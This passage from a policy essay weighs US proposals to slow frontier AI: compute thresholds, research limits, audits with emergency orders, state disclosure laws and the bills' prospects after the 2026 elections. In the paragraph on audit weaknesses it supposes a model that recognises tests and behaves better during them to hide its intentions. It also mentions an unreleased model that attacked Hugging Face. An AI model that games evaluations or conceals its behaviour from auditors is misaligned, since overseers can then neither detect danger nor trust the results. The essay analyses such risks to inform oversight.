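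The table shows how much that range matters. It uses an invented figure, 10²⁷ operations, for the computation a catastrophically dangerous model would take today. Eight H100s can perform about 10²³ operations in a year.

| Yearly fall in the compute required | Time until 10²⁵ operations are enough | Time until eight H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 10 times | 2 years | 4 years |
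| 60 times | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

A threshold that leaves a wide margin today could fail within a couple of years. Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some limits on AI research to restrain AI for more than a few months. He would restrict work that makes AI more capable in general and work on distributed training, which spreads one training run over many small sites.

Enforcing this would be unpleasant and difficult. Barnett suggests tracking the relatively few researchers who can advance the frontier and interviewing them regularly about their work. These researchers could move to a country that refused to cooperate, and a government might not let foreign inspectors into its secret programmes. In the United States, a ban on publishing new methods would face a First Amendment challenge. But his earlier study gives the conclusion some support, because about half of the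 methods he examined would have survived a severe cap on compute.

The need for research limits is the most persuasive part of the argument. It follows from nearly any estimate of algorithmic progress, and only the timing is in doubt. A compute threshold would slow that progress if researchers needed large training runs to find better methods, but progress would have to slow a lot for a fixed threshold to last a decade.

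AI that can do AI research would make these limits much harder to enforce. Interviewing people would achieve little if a model did the research. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so governments would have to monitor the use of small groups of chips as well as training. Even if a developer deleted the model, it could not prove to another country that no copy remained. Barnett considers 15 developments and rates five of them almost impossible to reverse, including algorithmic progress and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model.

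Reason reports that Casar now wants a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Such a bill could slow the erosion of thresholds more than a lower threshold would. But the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act uses the term only once and never defines it, and there is no clear line between an engineer who uses a model to write code and a model that runs the laboratory. A limit on the share of research that models do without human direction might be workable, though it would require inspectors with access to a company's internal work.

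Barnett's system could also leave a large overhang, which he doesn't discuss. Companies could keep buying chips to run existing models. Governments can locate those chips by tracking production, but tracking doesn't limit how many accumulate.

Several of his recommendations would be worth adopting even without a moratorium. Governments could require new chips to report their location, let small customers rent computing power in large data centres instead of buying chips, and make developers disclose their models' capabilities. These measures would be much less burdensome than a moratorium, and they would make a later one more likely to work.

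### Audits and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act, with its independent audits, would let development continue unless someone found a serious danger. Its emergency orders could also stop a company from using a model internally. This is a major advantage because the model that attacked Hugging Face and the one that sped up Anthropic's research were both unreleased.

An order against one model would cause a small jump at most. At 15 points a year, a company would lose less than four points of progress during a three-month suspension. It could end the suspension by repairing the fault, which gives developers a reason for safety work that a pause with a fixed end date does not. Competitors would continue in the meantime, so a careless company would lose ground to them.

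The main weakness of audits is that they can miss dangerous behaviour. If a model would fail one realistic test in ten, and the results are independent, an auditor would need 22 tests for a 90% chance of seeing at least one failure. A model that recognises tests and behaves better during them would pass more often, so audits would catch careless developers more reliably than they would catch a model that hides its intentions.

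The independence and standards of the auditors also matter. A developer that could choose and pay its own auditor might look for a lenient one, as companies have sometimes done with financial auditors. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Obernolte's office describes the June draft from which the FRONTIER Act came. That draft defines "independent verification organizations" and acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation.

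An older bill, S. 2938 in the U.S. Senate, would require more from developers before release. It would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy within 90 days and bar anyone from deploying an advanced system without giving the programme the information it requires. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, but a fine near that minimum would hardly deter Anthropic, whose reported revenue in July was about $178 million a day. A developer might also argue that purely internal use was not deployment.

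California and New York already have weaker versions of these duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours for incident reports. Both laws rely mostly on disclosure and fines that are small for a frontier developer. National Law Review predicts that state laws in California, New York, Colorado, Texas and Illinois will remain the standard in practice, because a Democratic Congress is much less likely to override them.

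Disclosure alone doesn't prevent harm, but officials need it to use emergency powers well. Audits backed by a power to suspend development are the restriction least likely to backfire. They restrict a developer only when there is some evidence of danger, they let little capability build up to be released when a restriction ends, and they don't restrict safety research. Their effect could be small, because they depend on a government being willing to issue an order against one of the country's most valuable companies.

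### Pacing the frontier

Some industry leaders now want limits on how fast AI advances. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

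Embedded evaluators could learn about a dangerous model months before its release, so a jump in capabilities inside a laboratory would be much less of a surprise. Barnett recommends a similar arrangement, with resident inspectors like those the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at power plants. Nuclear inspectors have legal authority, however, while an evaluator who is there by invitation can lose access after an unwelcome report.

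Coordinating the pace of development is harder. Competitors that agree to slow down risk breaking antitrust law, so they would probably need the government's permission. A voluntary agreement would also be weakest when it mattered most, because a company gains more by breaking it as the models become more valuable.

The AI Futures Project's proposed cap on each company's risk has no single end date, so developers would have less reason to prepare for one. A company could also move faster by making its models safer. But nobody yet knows how to measure the risk well enough. The cap also would not restrict a foreign rival, and in Gan's two-country model, a ceiling that slowed only the leader could make a catastrophe more likely.

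The group's Plan A deals with the rival by having the United States and China slow down together. Of the tests in the table, Plan A does best on who is covered and worst on what accumulates, because it would let chips build up for years. Limiting new data centres in both countries would reduce that danger, but it would also make a pause much more expensive, because customers would lose the computing power those chips could have provided.

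If both governments could verify such a limit, a joint slowdown with required safety research would probably lower catastrophic risk more than any other design. It also depends on the most things going right. Audits, incident reports and chip tracking would help prepare for it and would be useful even if it never happened.

### What could pass after the elections?

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Sanders, Casar and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act will have to reintroduce their bills in January unless the outgoing Congress passes them first. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report, describes plans for many more AI bills.

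MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence at the top of the agenda on the first day, and that Casar agreed. Democratic leaders have other priorities, which NDTV Profit's *AI Giants Could Face A Regulatory Reckoning As US Democrats Take Congress* lists as electricity bills, independent safety assessments and companies' liability for harm.

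Committee chairs will matter too. The Senate sent S. 5493 and S. 4214 to its Commerce Committee, which Senator Maria Cantwell is likely to lead. According to National Law Review, her framework calls for enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and compulsory incident reports. Her framework is much closer to the FRONTIER Act than to either of Sanders's bills. Democrats are also divided over whether AI companies should need a licence, or a federal charter like a bank's.

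Even if a bill won the necessary 60 votes in the Senate, the president could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. President Trump has said he is "100% in favor" of superintelligence, and The Standard reports that his Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licensing of new models. A pause or a data-centre moratorium therefore has almost no chance of becoming law before he leaves office in January 2029, unless an incident much worse than the Hugging Face attack changes many Republicans' minds.

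Audit requirements have better prospects because some Republicans already support them, and sponsors could attach them to a defence or spending bill that the president would be reluctant to veto. Republican Senator Josh Hawley has introduced a bill on developers' liability. Casar thinks his narrower bill on self-improving AI might also win Republican votes. Limits on chip exports could come soonest, since Crowell & Moring expects Congress may act on them before the new members arrive.
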